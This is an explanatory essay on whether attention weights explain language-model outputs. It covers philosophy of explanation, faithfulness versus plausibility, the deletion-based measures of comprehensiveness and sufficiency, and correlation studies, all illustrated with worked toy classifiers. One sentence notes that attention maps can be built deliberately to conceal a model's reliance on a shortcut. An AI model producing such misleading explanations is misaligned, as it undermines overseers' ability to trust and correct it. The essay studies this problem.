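# When Does an Internal Quantity Explain a Model's Behavior?

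## What is being explained, and what an attention weight is

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the constants in these calculations, which are called parameters. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its internal quantities. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies why networks behave as they do, often explain an output by citing one of these quantities. For example, they might say that a model classified a review as negative because its attention was mostly on the word "waste". Whether such a claim explains the output depends partly on how the network works and partly on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s.

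Neural networks are hard to understand even though anyone who has the parameters can read every number in the network and recompute any output exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast this access with the natural sciences, where instruments limit what anyone can observe. Interpretability researchers can observe exactly, repeat experiments perfectly and overwrite any internal value, yet they still do not understand the networks. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described the same gap earlier. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects. After training, millions of parameters hold what it has learned, and a person who has all of them still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the parameters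 and the arithmetic. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but people cannot draw from those facts the principles behind the behavior, or use them to decide what to do.

Networks are hard to explain partly because they are large. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to avoid losing in any of the 255,168 possible games, with Go, where nobody knows a compact way to state how good a position is. They suspect that networks for complicated tasks resemble Go, and they recommend studying how networks learn rather than what they have learned. Even a short description would not necessarily explain a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original data, but it is far from obvious that it helps anyone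 understand the data better. A useful explanation leaves out most of the network's numbers, and which ones it can leave out depends on the question.

### Explanandum, explanans and contrast class

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 paper, which shaped the modern philosophical debate about explanation, called the sentence that describes a phenomenon the explanandum and the sentences that account for it the explanans (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*). Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) brought these terms to researchers who work on language models in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. For a network, the explanandum is one output or a regular pattern of outputs, and the explanans is an internal quantity together with a claim about it. The claim is necessary because a number such as 0.7 explains nothing by itself. Even an accurate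 description may not be an explanation. For example, a bird guidebook can describe a species accurately without telling a biologist why the species has those features.

In Hempel and Oppenheim's theory, an explanation is a sound deduction of the fact to be explained from premises that include at least one law of nature. Recomputing an output nearly meets this standard, with the network's arithmetic in place of the law, which is a reason to distrust the standard. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a counterexample: no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant; John Jones is a man who regularly takes them; therefore Jones does not get pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills are not why Jones doesn't get pregnant. Irrelevant premises ruin an explanation even when the argument is sound, and a full recomputation includes every number in the network, relevant or not.

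What is being explained can also be more or less general. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted to cover both single events, such as a half-submerged oar looking bent on one occasion, and general regularities, such as the fact that light obeys the law of refraction. Work on neural networks has the same split. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two lines of research on circuits, which are subgraphs of a network's computation that represent the parts and connections behind a behavior. Query-level work traces how the network reached its decision on one particular input. Capability-level work looks for a minimal set of components that reproduces an ability, such as comparing two numbers, over a whole dataset, and it succeeds if that set recovers the model's performance on the dataset. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the other, because a component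 that matters a great deal on average can have no effect on a particular output, and a trace of one output may reveal little about how the network produces the next.

Even for a single output, "why this output?" does not fully specify a question. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which is specified by a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason the questioner wants, such as the events that led up to the fact or the function it serves. "Why is this conductor warped?" can mean why this conductor rather than that one, or why it is warped rather than still in its old shape. If somebody asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, "Eve offered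 him an apple" is a fair answer. Explaining why he ate it rather than refused it requires a motive. A direct answer therefore has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", and it presupposes that P is true and that everything else in the contrast class X is false.

People seem to explain an event relative to another event that did not happen, even when nobody has named the alternative, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on research in the social sciences. The contrast may be between two properties of one object, two objects, or one object at two times. For example, a classifier might score film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and give one of them 0.04. Someone may want to know why the score was low rather than high, why this review got 0.04 when a similar one got 0.9, or why it gets 0.04 today when it got 0.4 before the last round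 of training. One internal quantity may not answer all three questions. A true answer to the wrong question can be useless. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

A two-way classifier has an obvious alternative to each answer, but a language model chooses each next token (a word or a piece of one) from tens of thousands, so no single alternative is obvious. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2, an early language model, the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Standard methods for scoring the influence of input words usually give the highest scores to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" but little else. Yin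 and Neubig instead scored each word by its effect on the gap between the model's scores for the actual token and a chosen alternative. In one version, they erase a word, measure how far the score for "barking" falls, and subtract how far the score for "crying" falls. The contrastive scores highlighted "dog" when the alternative was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking".

They also ran a larger test on pairs of English sentences in which grammar determines which word should guide the model's choice. For example, "teenagers" calls for "themselves" rather than "herself". In both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores identified that word better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The test assumes that the models rely on the word grammar picks out, so it is weaker evidence about how the models work than about how much the answer changes with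 the question.

A well-known objection to van Fraassen's theory, made by Philip Kitcher and Salmon in 1987, is that it puts no limits on the relevance relation. If we define a relation of "astral influence", the positions of the planets explain the hour of somebody's death. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules such a relation out. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the background science does much to determine what counts as an explanation, and the theory of questions contributes rather little. Interpretability has no settled science that could rule out irrelevant relations. Naming the contrast class makes clear what somebody is asking about a network, but it doesn't settle which internal quantities could count as an answer.

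### Attention in a recurrent classifier

Researchers have disputed the attention weight more than any other quantity proposed as an explanation of a model's behavior. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one position's vector contributes to a weighted sum. The dispute began in 2019 over a kind of text classifier that now looks old-fashioned, a recurrent network with a single layer of attention on top. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information along as it goes. Jain and Wallace (2019) describe the design in *Attention is not Explanation*.

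1. An embedding table turns each word into a vector.
2. An encoder reads these vectors in order and produces a hidden state hₜ, again a vector, for each position t. The main encoder in Jain and Wallace's experiments was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs through the text once in each direction.
3. A scoring function compares each hidden state with a query vector and returns an attention score sₜ. In question answering, for example, the query represents the question. One common function is the dot product of hₜ and the query, divided by the square root of their length.
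4. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights: αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.95 give weights of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.
5. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. A final layer with parameters θ converts the sum into the output, ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ), where σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1.

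Since the final layer takes a plain dot product before the sigmoid, the output also equals σ(Σₜ αₜuₜ), where uₜ = θ · hₜ. Each position has its own output score uₜ, which raises or lowers the output, and the attention weight αₜ sets how much that score counts.

The weight αₜ multiplies the hidden state hₜ, which may be quite different from the word at position t because a BiLSTM's hidden state can carry information from the entire text. Jain and Wallace also tried a much simpler "average" encoder, in which hₜ is the embedding of word t after one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity, so it contains no information about the other words.

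### Attention in a transformer

Current AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, which apply attention many times. In the standard design, which Barez and colleagues review, the network keeps one hidden state for each position, and every layer adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head multiplies every position's hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. For position t, the head takes the dot product of qₜ with the key of each position it can attend to, divides by the square root of the dimension of these vectors, and applies softmax. This gives the attention weights of position t, which again add up to 1. The head then sums the value vectors using these weights and uses another matrix to convert the sum to the size of the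 residual stream. The layer adds the contributions of all its heads to the hidden state at t. A second block, the multi-layer perceptron, then transforms each position separately before the next layer begins.

Some recent models handle keys and values differently but keep the weighted sum. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 compresses them.

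The recurrent classifier has one set of attention weights per text, and its output depends on the words only through that one weighted sum. A transformer has a set for each position in every head of every layer. With 32 layers of 32 heads, a text of 1,000 tokens produces about half a billion weights, even if each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. From the second layer on, the hidden states being weighted already contain information from other positions. Information can also reach the output without passing through a given head, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. So "the attention on this word" is a single number in the classifier, but in a transformer it can refer to many different numbers, and anyone reporting it has to choose among them or average them.

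### Why a heatmap looks like an explanation

A heatmap colors each word of a text according to its attention weight. Jain and Wallace show one for a review whose writer called a film a waste of time. Their BiLSTM classifier gave the review a score of 0.01, which is firmly negative, and a reader could easily conclude from the coloring that the word "waste" was responsible.

People have understandable reasons for reading attention weights as measures of importance. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like shares of the credit. The network multiplies by them to produce its output, whereas a score that an outside method assigns afterwards plays no part in producing it. The weights often fall on words that a human reader would have underlined. They also come "for free", as Grimsley and colleagues put it, with no further analysis. In *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms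 in Deep Learning*, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) call each weight a direct indication of how important its vector is relative to the others. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues did not claim this when they introduced the technique for machine translation; Grimsley and colleagues point out that its purpose was accuracy. Jain and Wallace printed the heatmap to dispute what people infer from it.

### Two models with the same heatmap

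Two invented classifiers, Model A and Model B, both read the words "film was dreadful" and assign them attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Each model outputs the sigmoid of the weighted sum of three output scores, and the models differ only in those scores.

| | Attention weight | Output score, Model A | Output score, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.1 | 0 | −3 |
| was | 0.2 | 0 | −3 |
| dreadful | 0.7 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
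| Weighted sum | | −3.15 | −3.14 |
| Output | | about 0.04 | about 0.04 |

In Model A, the score at each position depends only on the word at that position, as with the "average" encoder, and the neutral words "film" and "was" get 0. In Model B, the encoder has mixed information across the words, as a BiLSTM can, so much of the −3 at "film" may come from "dreadful" two words later.

The heatmaps for Model A and Model B look identical, with the same words in the same shades beside the same output. The sentence "The output was negative rather than positive because attention fell on 'dreadful'" fits everything either heatmap shows. Whether it explains the output of Model A, Model B, both or neither depends on what an explanation has to get right besides the attention weights.

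## Faithful explanations and plausible explanations

Model A and Model B share the same heatmap, so it will convince the same people in both cases, even if it is right about only one of the models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output.

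An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose a separate program, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a sentence to explain each output of a classifier. The sentences will probably sound sensible, but nothing in the program's training ties them to the classifier's computation. For the opposite case, AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) describes a hypothetical system whose predictions rest on the belief that the god of thunder is angry. Hardly anyone would find that explanation satisfying, but it would be faithful, and the system's designer would need it to correct the system.

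### Why the difference matters

In Jacovi and Goldberg's main example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

Checking whether people make better decisions with explanations than without them doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though every highlight is wrong about what the model used.

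They therefore say that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. This reason is slightly too strong, since anyone can work through a model as small as Model A and check a claim about it, but it holds for networks of realistic size. They also rule out comparison with correct answers, because an explanation of a mistake should be as faithful as an explanation of a success. They want the same tests applied to methods that people call interpretable by design, as some once called attention.

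They also objected that researchers treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and then refuted one method after another with a counterexample. An explanation leaves out most of the process it describes, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and they called a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, but left open how to measure it. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for others.

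Soon afterwards they found a gap in the definition. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examines classifiers built in two parts, where the first part selects some words and the second receives only those. The selected words seem to be a faithful explanation by construction. But the first part could determine the answer by itself and encode it in the pattern of its selections, for example by picking words near the start of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict such a classifier's answer from the pattern alone. On film reviews it scored 69% for one design, against 50% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the second part used the pattern, but nothing in the design prevents it. The selection accurately shows which words the second part received, but a reader who takes it to show how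 the model interpreted those words may still be wrong.

### Measuring plausibility

Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with words that people have marked. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in which human annotators had marked rationales, the passages that support the right answer. If a method selects a set of words, they divide the number of words that are both selected and marked by the number that are either, and they count a match when the result is above 0.5. Attention gives every word a weight instead of selecting some, so they go through the words from highest weight to lowest. At each step they record the share of words so far that the annotators had marked (precision) and the share of all marked words found so far (recall). The area under the resulting curve is close to 1 if the marked words come first.

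People do not agree perfectly about which words matter. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets for which DeYoung and colleagues report it, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Explanations written in sentences are harder to compare this way, so researchers ask people to rate them for qualities such as clarity, coherence and helpfulness. Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, and Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers often do it for only a small sample.

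If an annotator marks "dreadful" in "film was dreadful", the heatmaps of Model A and Model B both get a perfect score. This kind of measure can't distinguish the two models because it compares the heatmaps only with human annotations, not with the models themselves.

### Is a sense of understanding evidence?

Some philosophers give the human side of explanation a larger role. Grimsley and colleagues describe a family of psychological theories that treat explanations as producing a sense of understanding in their users. They think explanations based on attention succeed only by this standard. They list the philosophers J. D. Trout, Henk de Regt and Kareem Khalifa under this heading, although Trout's paper attacks the idea that a sense of understanding shows anything.

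Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, accepts that scientists use the feeling of understanding to decide which explanations to believe, but argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Galen, for example, presumably felt that he understood melancholy when he attributed it to black bile. Trout traces much of the feeling to two well-documented psychological biases.

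Hindsight can distort people's memory of how likely they thought an event was. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to outcomes they thought had happened, and lower odds to those they thought had not. Someone explaining an event also knows the outcome already, so hindsight can affect them in the same way.

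The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, people picked the most common cause of death in the United States and stated the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1. Physicists and economists make the same kind of error in their own fields. Trout worries that people stop looking once an explanation feels right, so false explanations that feel right survive longer. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) raises a similar worry about science. It starts from experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil in which ordinary people routinely overestimated how deeply they understood things.

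A feeling is evidence for an explanation only if people have it more often when the explanation is true than when it is false. Trout denies that the sense of understanding meets even this standard, but the 1977 figures suggest a milder conclusion. People were right more often when they were more confident, so their confidence was some evidence that they were right, though far weaker evidence than they thought.

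Feeling convinced by an explanation is even weaker evidence that it is true when the explanation is about a neural network. If a developer trains a program to write convincing explanations, people will feel convinced whether or not the explanations are true. Trout mentions a study in which intensive feedback removed overconfidence, but someone who reads a heatmap rarely finds out whether it was right.

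De Regt replied to Trout by arguing that understanding, conceived pragmatically, matters to knowledge, and Khalifa also treats explanation as a means to understanding. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places Trout and de Regt at opposite ends of a spectrum, with Trout's account objective and de Regt's dependent on context. But on both accounts, people show understanding by what they can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

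It is easier to test what people can do with an explanation than how they feel about it. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. In a harder version, they would predict what the output would be if "dreadful" were missing. Readers of the heatmap would have to give the same answer for Model A and Model B, and that answer could be wrong for one of them. The first version is too easy because an explanation such as "this review is clearly negative" lets anyone predict the output without describing how the model produced it.

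### Measuring faithfulness by removing words

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and don't rely on human judgment. If the words highlighted in a heatmap mattered to the model, then removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into formulas. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that model m gives to class j for text x, where j is the class the model predicted for the full text, and let r be the words the explanation picks out.

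- comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ
- sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, which means the model loses confidence when the words the explanation identifies are removed. Despite the name, it should have low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how much the probability drops when the model sees only those words.

Heatmaps give weights instead of a set of words, so someone has to choose a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by weight and average the results.

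Both formulas are easy to work out for "film was dreadful" with r = "dreadful". In Model A, "film" and "was" have output scores of 0, so without "dreadful" the weighted sum is 0 and the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. In Model B, "film" and "was" have scores of −3, and the result depends on whether the encoder carried those scores over from "dreadful", in which case they disappear when it is removed, or whether the two words have them regardless of the rest of the text, in which case they stay.

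| | P(negative), full text | Without "dreadful" | Only "dreadful" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.46 | −0.03 |
| Model B, scores carried over from "dreadful" | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Model B, scores fixed | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The version of Model B with fixed scores would have classified almost any text about a film as negative. Measuring comprehensiveness reveals this, but measuring sufficiency does not, because nearly any word is enough to produce a negative classification in that model.

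Neither measure distinguishes Model A from the other version of Model B. The output depends on "dreadful" in both models, but the weight of 0.7 does not capture how the word matters in Model B, where nearly a third of the weighted sum reaches the output through the positions of "film" and "was". Someone who assumes the weight does capture this will not discover the mistake by deleting words.

### Inputs the model never trained on

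The main objection to these tests is that a text with words missing, such as "film was", is unlike anything in the training data. If a real classifier's output changes on this fragment, the missing word may have mattered, or the classifier may behave erratically on fragments. Replacing the word with a blank or a random word has the same problem.

One reply is to use only interventions that the model has learned to handle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. Agreement requires the explanation's scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how an intervention on the model or its input changes the output. Validity requires that training covered interventions of that kind.

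They work at Guide Labs, which makes Steerling-8B, a language model designed to meet both conditions. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in each text, anywhere from none to all, with a mask symbol, and the model learns to restore them. Masked texts are therefore ordinary inputs for Steerling-8B, so masking a word to see its effect is a valid test.

Validity seems the right requirement, but most language models learn to predict the next token of intact text, so it rules out the deletion test for them without supplying another. Retraining such a model on masked text means explaining a different model. Even with masking, a model that has learned to fill gaps may guess the missing word from its neighbors, so a small change in output can mean that the word was easy to guess rather than that the model didn't use it.

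Agreement can be too easy to satisfy. If each word's score is the measured effect of masking that word, the scores predict those effects perfectly. Agreement becomes demanding only when someone uses the scores to predict something new, such as the effect of masking three words together.

Sun describes work that modifies the deletion test by perturbing the words' vectors instead of removing the words, which makes the inputs less unnatural. Sun still advises treating comprehensiveness and sufficiency as specific diagnostic tests and considering them alongside other properties of an explanation.

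### Whether the measures agree

Different measures of faithfulness often rank explanations differently, though they should roughly agree if faithfulness comes in degrees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Richard Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular measures, and that the method ranked highest by one measure often comes last on another. ERASER's results also show such a disagreement. Compared with gradient scores, which reflect how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a word's vector, attention had worse comprehensiveness on all seven datasets but better sufficiency on five.

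It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose a classifier reads "dreadful, not good" and gives a probability of 0.95 to "negative".

- "Dreadful" alone gives 0.90, and so does the text without it, because "not good" is also negative. Its sufficiency is 0.05 and its comprehensiveness is 0.05.
- "Not" alone gives 0.50, and without it the text reads "dreadful, good", which gives 0.60. Its sufficiency is 0.45 and its comprehensiveness is 0.35.

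"Dreadful" is the better explanation by sufficiency and "not" is the better one by comprehensiveness. Neither measure has made an error.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the changes predicted from the importance scores and the changes that occur. They argue that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete because highlighting a word could mean either that the output depended on the word or that the word was enough to produce the output. Only the purpose of the explanation can settle which of these claims has to be accurate.

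Shanklin and colleagues use American lending law as their test case. A creditor who turns down an application must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules allows the creditor to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. These two contrast classes can produce different reasons. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge a risk in leaving the choice to the setting, since a company with several defensible measures can pick the explanation that is hardest to contest.

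Measures for explanations written in words also disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to the explanations that four older language models gave for their answers to ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The tests disagreed on 36% of cases for Mistral-7B and 54% for Llama-70B, with an average of 48%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Part of the disagreement arises because one test was more lenient. It passed explanations that the other failed about twice as often as the reverse.

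Sun tested whether training a language model to do better on one measure of the faithfulness of its chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, also improves its results on other measures. Some of these measures edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Others make the model unlearn what a reasoning step contains. Gains on one editing measure did not consistently carry over, even to other editing measures. Sun concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. The result would also fit models learning to satisfy a particular test, so it is weaker evidence than disagreement between measures on models that nobody has trained for the test.

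All eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyze, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, compare the model's output on the original text with its output on altered texts, without using any measurements from inside the network. They can support or undermine a claim about which words mattered, but they don't directly test a claim about an attention weight, which concerns what happens between the input and the output.

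### Whether the two standards conflict in practice

On ERASER's film reviews, the explanations that agreed best with people were not the ones that did best on comprehensiveness. All the methods explained the same classifier. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text.

| Source of the word scores | Match with human marks (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
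|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven datasets and the best match with human marks on five. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, its comprehensiveness was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores. DeYoung and colleagues read this as support for earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful. The classifiers did poorly on two of the datasets, where differences between methods mean little, but the pattern holds on most of the others.

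An explanation can be both faithful and plausible. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) compared six methods on sentiment, user requests and news topics, using the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, and LIME generally did best on faithfulness. They also shared more than 60% of their top four words with the human-style ranking on the sentiment and request datasets. Attention did worse, with a comprehensiveness of 0.44 on news topics with BERT, compared with 0.89 for Shapley values.

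The "human" ranking in this study came from GPT-4, which Lu and Ma had checked against a single researcher. On news topics, GPT-4's word choices scored 0.58 for comprehensiveness, better than attention, although GPT-4 had no access to the network and had only picked words that fit the label. This makes sense if the classifiers mostly relied on the words a person would point to, in which case a plausible explanation will usually be faithful too.

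Sun's results are also mixed. Explanations that pair related phrases from different parts of a text showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human marks. But when Sun and colleagues used highlights to guide the explanations that language models write, the explanations became more faithful, and people generally rated them more helpful and less repetitive.

Whether a faithful explanation is also plausible depends largely on the model. It is when the model uses the evidence a person would use, but not when the model has learned a shortcut, such as treating every text that mentions a film as negative. Developers most need explanations to reveal these shortcuts, but a method chosen because it agrees with human annotations is likely to hide them. Developers can also deliberately make attention maps that conceal a model's reliance on a shortcut.

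## Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights show which words mattered to a model, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace made this a condition for attention to count as a faithful explanation, and also required that different attention weights produce different outputs. Researchers can check the agreement without asking people which words look important. But low agreement could mean that attention is wrong, the other measure is wrong, or the two measure different things.

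### Gradients, leave-one-out and Kendall's tau

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures. One is the leave-one-out score, the change in the model's output when someone deletes a word and runs the model again. With two classes, this is the change in the probability of either class.

A gradient score measures how fast a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. The input at each position is a list with a 1 for the word that occurs there and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The score is the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to that 1. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when they took the derivative, to find how the output responds to a word given the attention shown in the heatmap. Deleting a word, by contrast, lets the attention on the remaining words change.

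They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings. It is calculated from every pair of words. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings, D pairs are in opposite orders and there are no ties, then τ = (C − D) / (C + D). Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and reversed rankings give −1.

The leave-one-out scores for "film was dreadful" are easy to compute for Model A and both versions of Model B if the attention weights of the remaining words are rescaled proportionally to add up to 1.

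| Word removed | Attention weight | Model A | Model B, scores carried over from "dreadful" | Model B, scores fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| was | 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| dreadful | 0.7 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.0059 |

Tau is 1 in all three cases because each column ranks the words in the same order as attention. Yet in the last column, removing "dreadful" changes almost nothing. Because tau ignores the size of the scores, even perfect agreement can't establish that a heatmap accurately shows how much a word mattered, so agreement is at most necessary for a good explanation.

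### Results for recurrent and simple encoders

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on seven datasets, including film reviews, hospital records and newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. They also covered question answering and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They calculated tau for each test text and averaged the results. The ranges below span the averages for different classes or tasks.

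| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | "Average" encoder, attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
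| bAbI (three simple question tasks) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI (language inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The correlations for the BiLSTM are weak but mostly positive. In the hospital records, which average about 2,000 words, almost every text had a statistically significant correlation, because a long text has enough word pairs to detect even a weak one. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention does not agree strongly or consistently with standard importance scores when the encoder is recurrent. They admitted that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

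### Why mixing words lowers the correlation

The "average" encoder does much better because each of its hidden states contains information about only one word. The classifier's formula shows why this matters. The output is ŷ = σ(Σₛ αₛuₛ), so with the attention weights held constant, its derivative with respect to the word at position t is:

ŷ(1 − ŷ) · Σₛ αₛ · ∂uₛ/∂xₜ

In the "average" encoder, the word at t affects only its own output score uₜ. Every other term in the sum is zero, which leaves ŷ(1 − ŷ) · αₜ · ∂uₜ/∂xₜ. The attention weight is a factor in the gradient score, so the two rankings will be similar unless the words differ greatly in how strongly they affect their output scores. In a BiLSTM, the word at t can affect the output score at every position. A word with almost no attention can therefore have a high gradient score, because its neighbors' hidden states carry information about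 it.

Some of the agreement for the simple encoder therefore results from how the comparison is set up. But leave-one-out scores, which don't hold attention constant, show a similar gap. Their correlation with attention was about 0.375 higher on average for the simple encoder than for the BiLSTM.

Jain and Wallace also suspected that this mixing was the cause. Their result is evidence against the claim that a *word* mattered most because it received 70% of the attention. It has much less bearing on the claim that the hidden state at that position supplied 70% of the weighted sum, which is true by definition.

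### Whether the other measures agree with each other

The correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out. SNLI was the only exception. Without this difference, attention's disagreement with the other two measures would mean little, since Jain and Wallace did not regard either as the truth. They also acknowledged that a text's many unimportant words could add noise to tau, which counts the order of "the" and "of" as much as the order of "dreadful" and "film". But that noise should also reduce the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out.

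This defense works for the BiLSTM but not for a transformer. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five other methods (LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values) on five datasets. On a BiLSTM, the five methods had an average tau of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention, which fits the earlier finding. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, they averaged 0.11 with each other and 0.17 with attention, so they no longer agreed more with each other than with attention. In one extreme case, the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on SST sentences was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

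Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using agreement to grade explanations unless they know the correct ranking. If all the methods disagree, at most one can be close to an ideal ranking, and the correlations don't show which. There may also be no single ideal ranking. When two words together produce a contradiction, it isn't clear that either is more important. Redundant words cause a similar problem, because leave-one-out can give each of them a low score.

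Later work suggests that such disagreement is common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that explanation methods also disagreed on models that make predictions from tables of data, and that the disagreement may grow as models become more complex. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighboring words often are. In one test, adding small random changes to DistilBERT's parameters produced ten variants. For 88% of 59 pairs of neighboring tokens, the order of importance flipped in more than a tenth of comparisons. The figure was 14.5% for variants made by further training, which changes the parameters much less, so the 88% overstates how unstable rankings are in practice.

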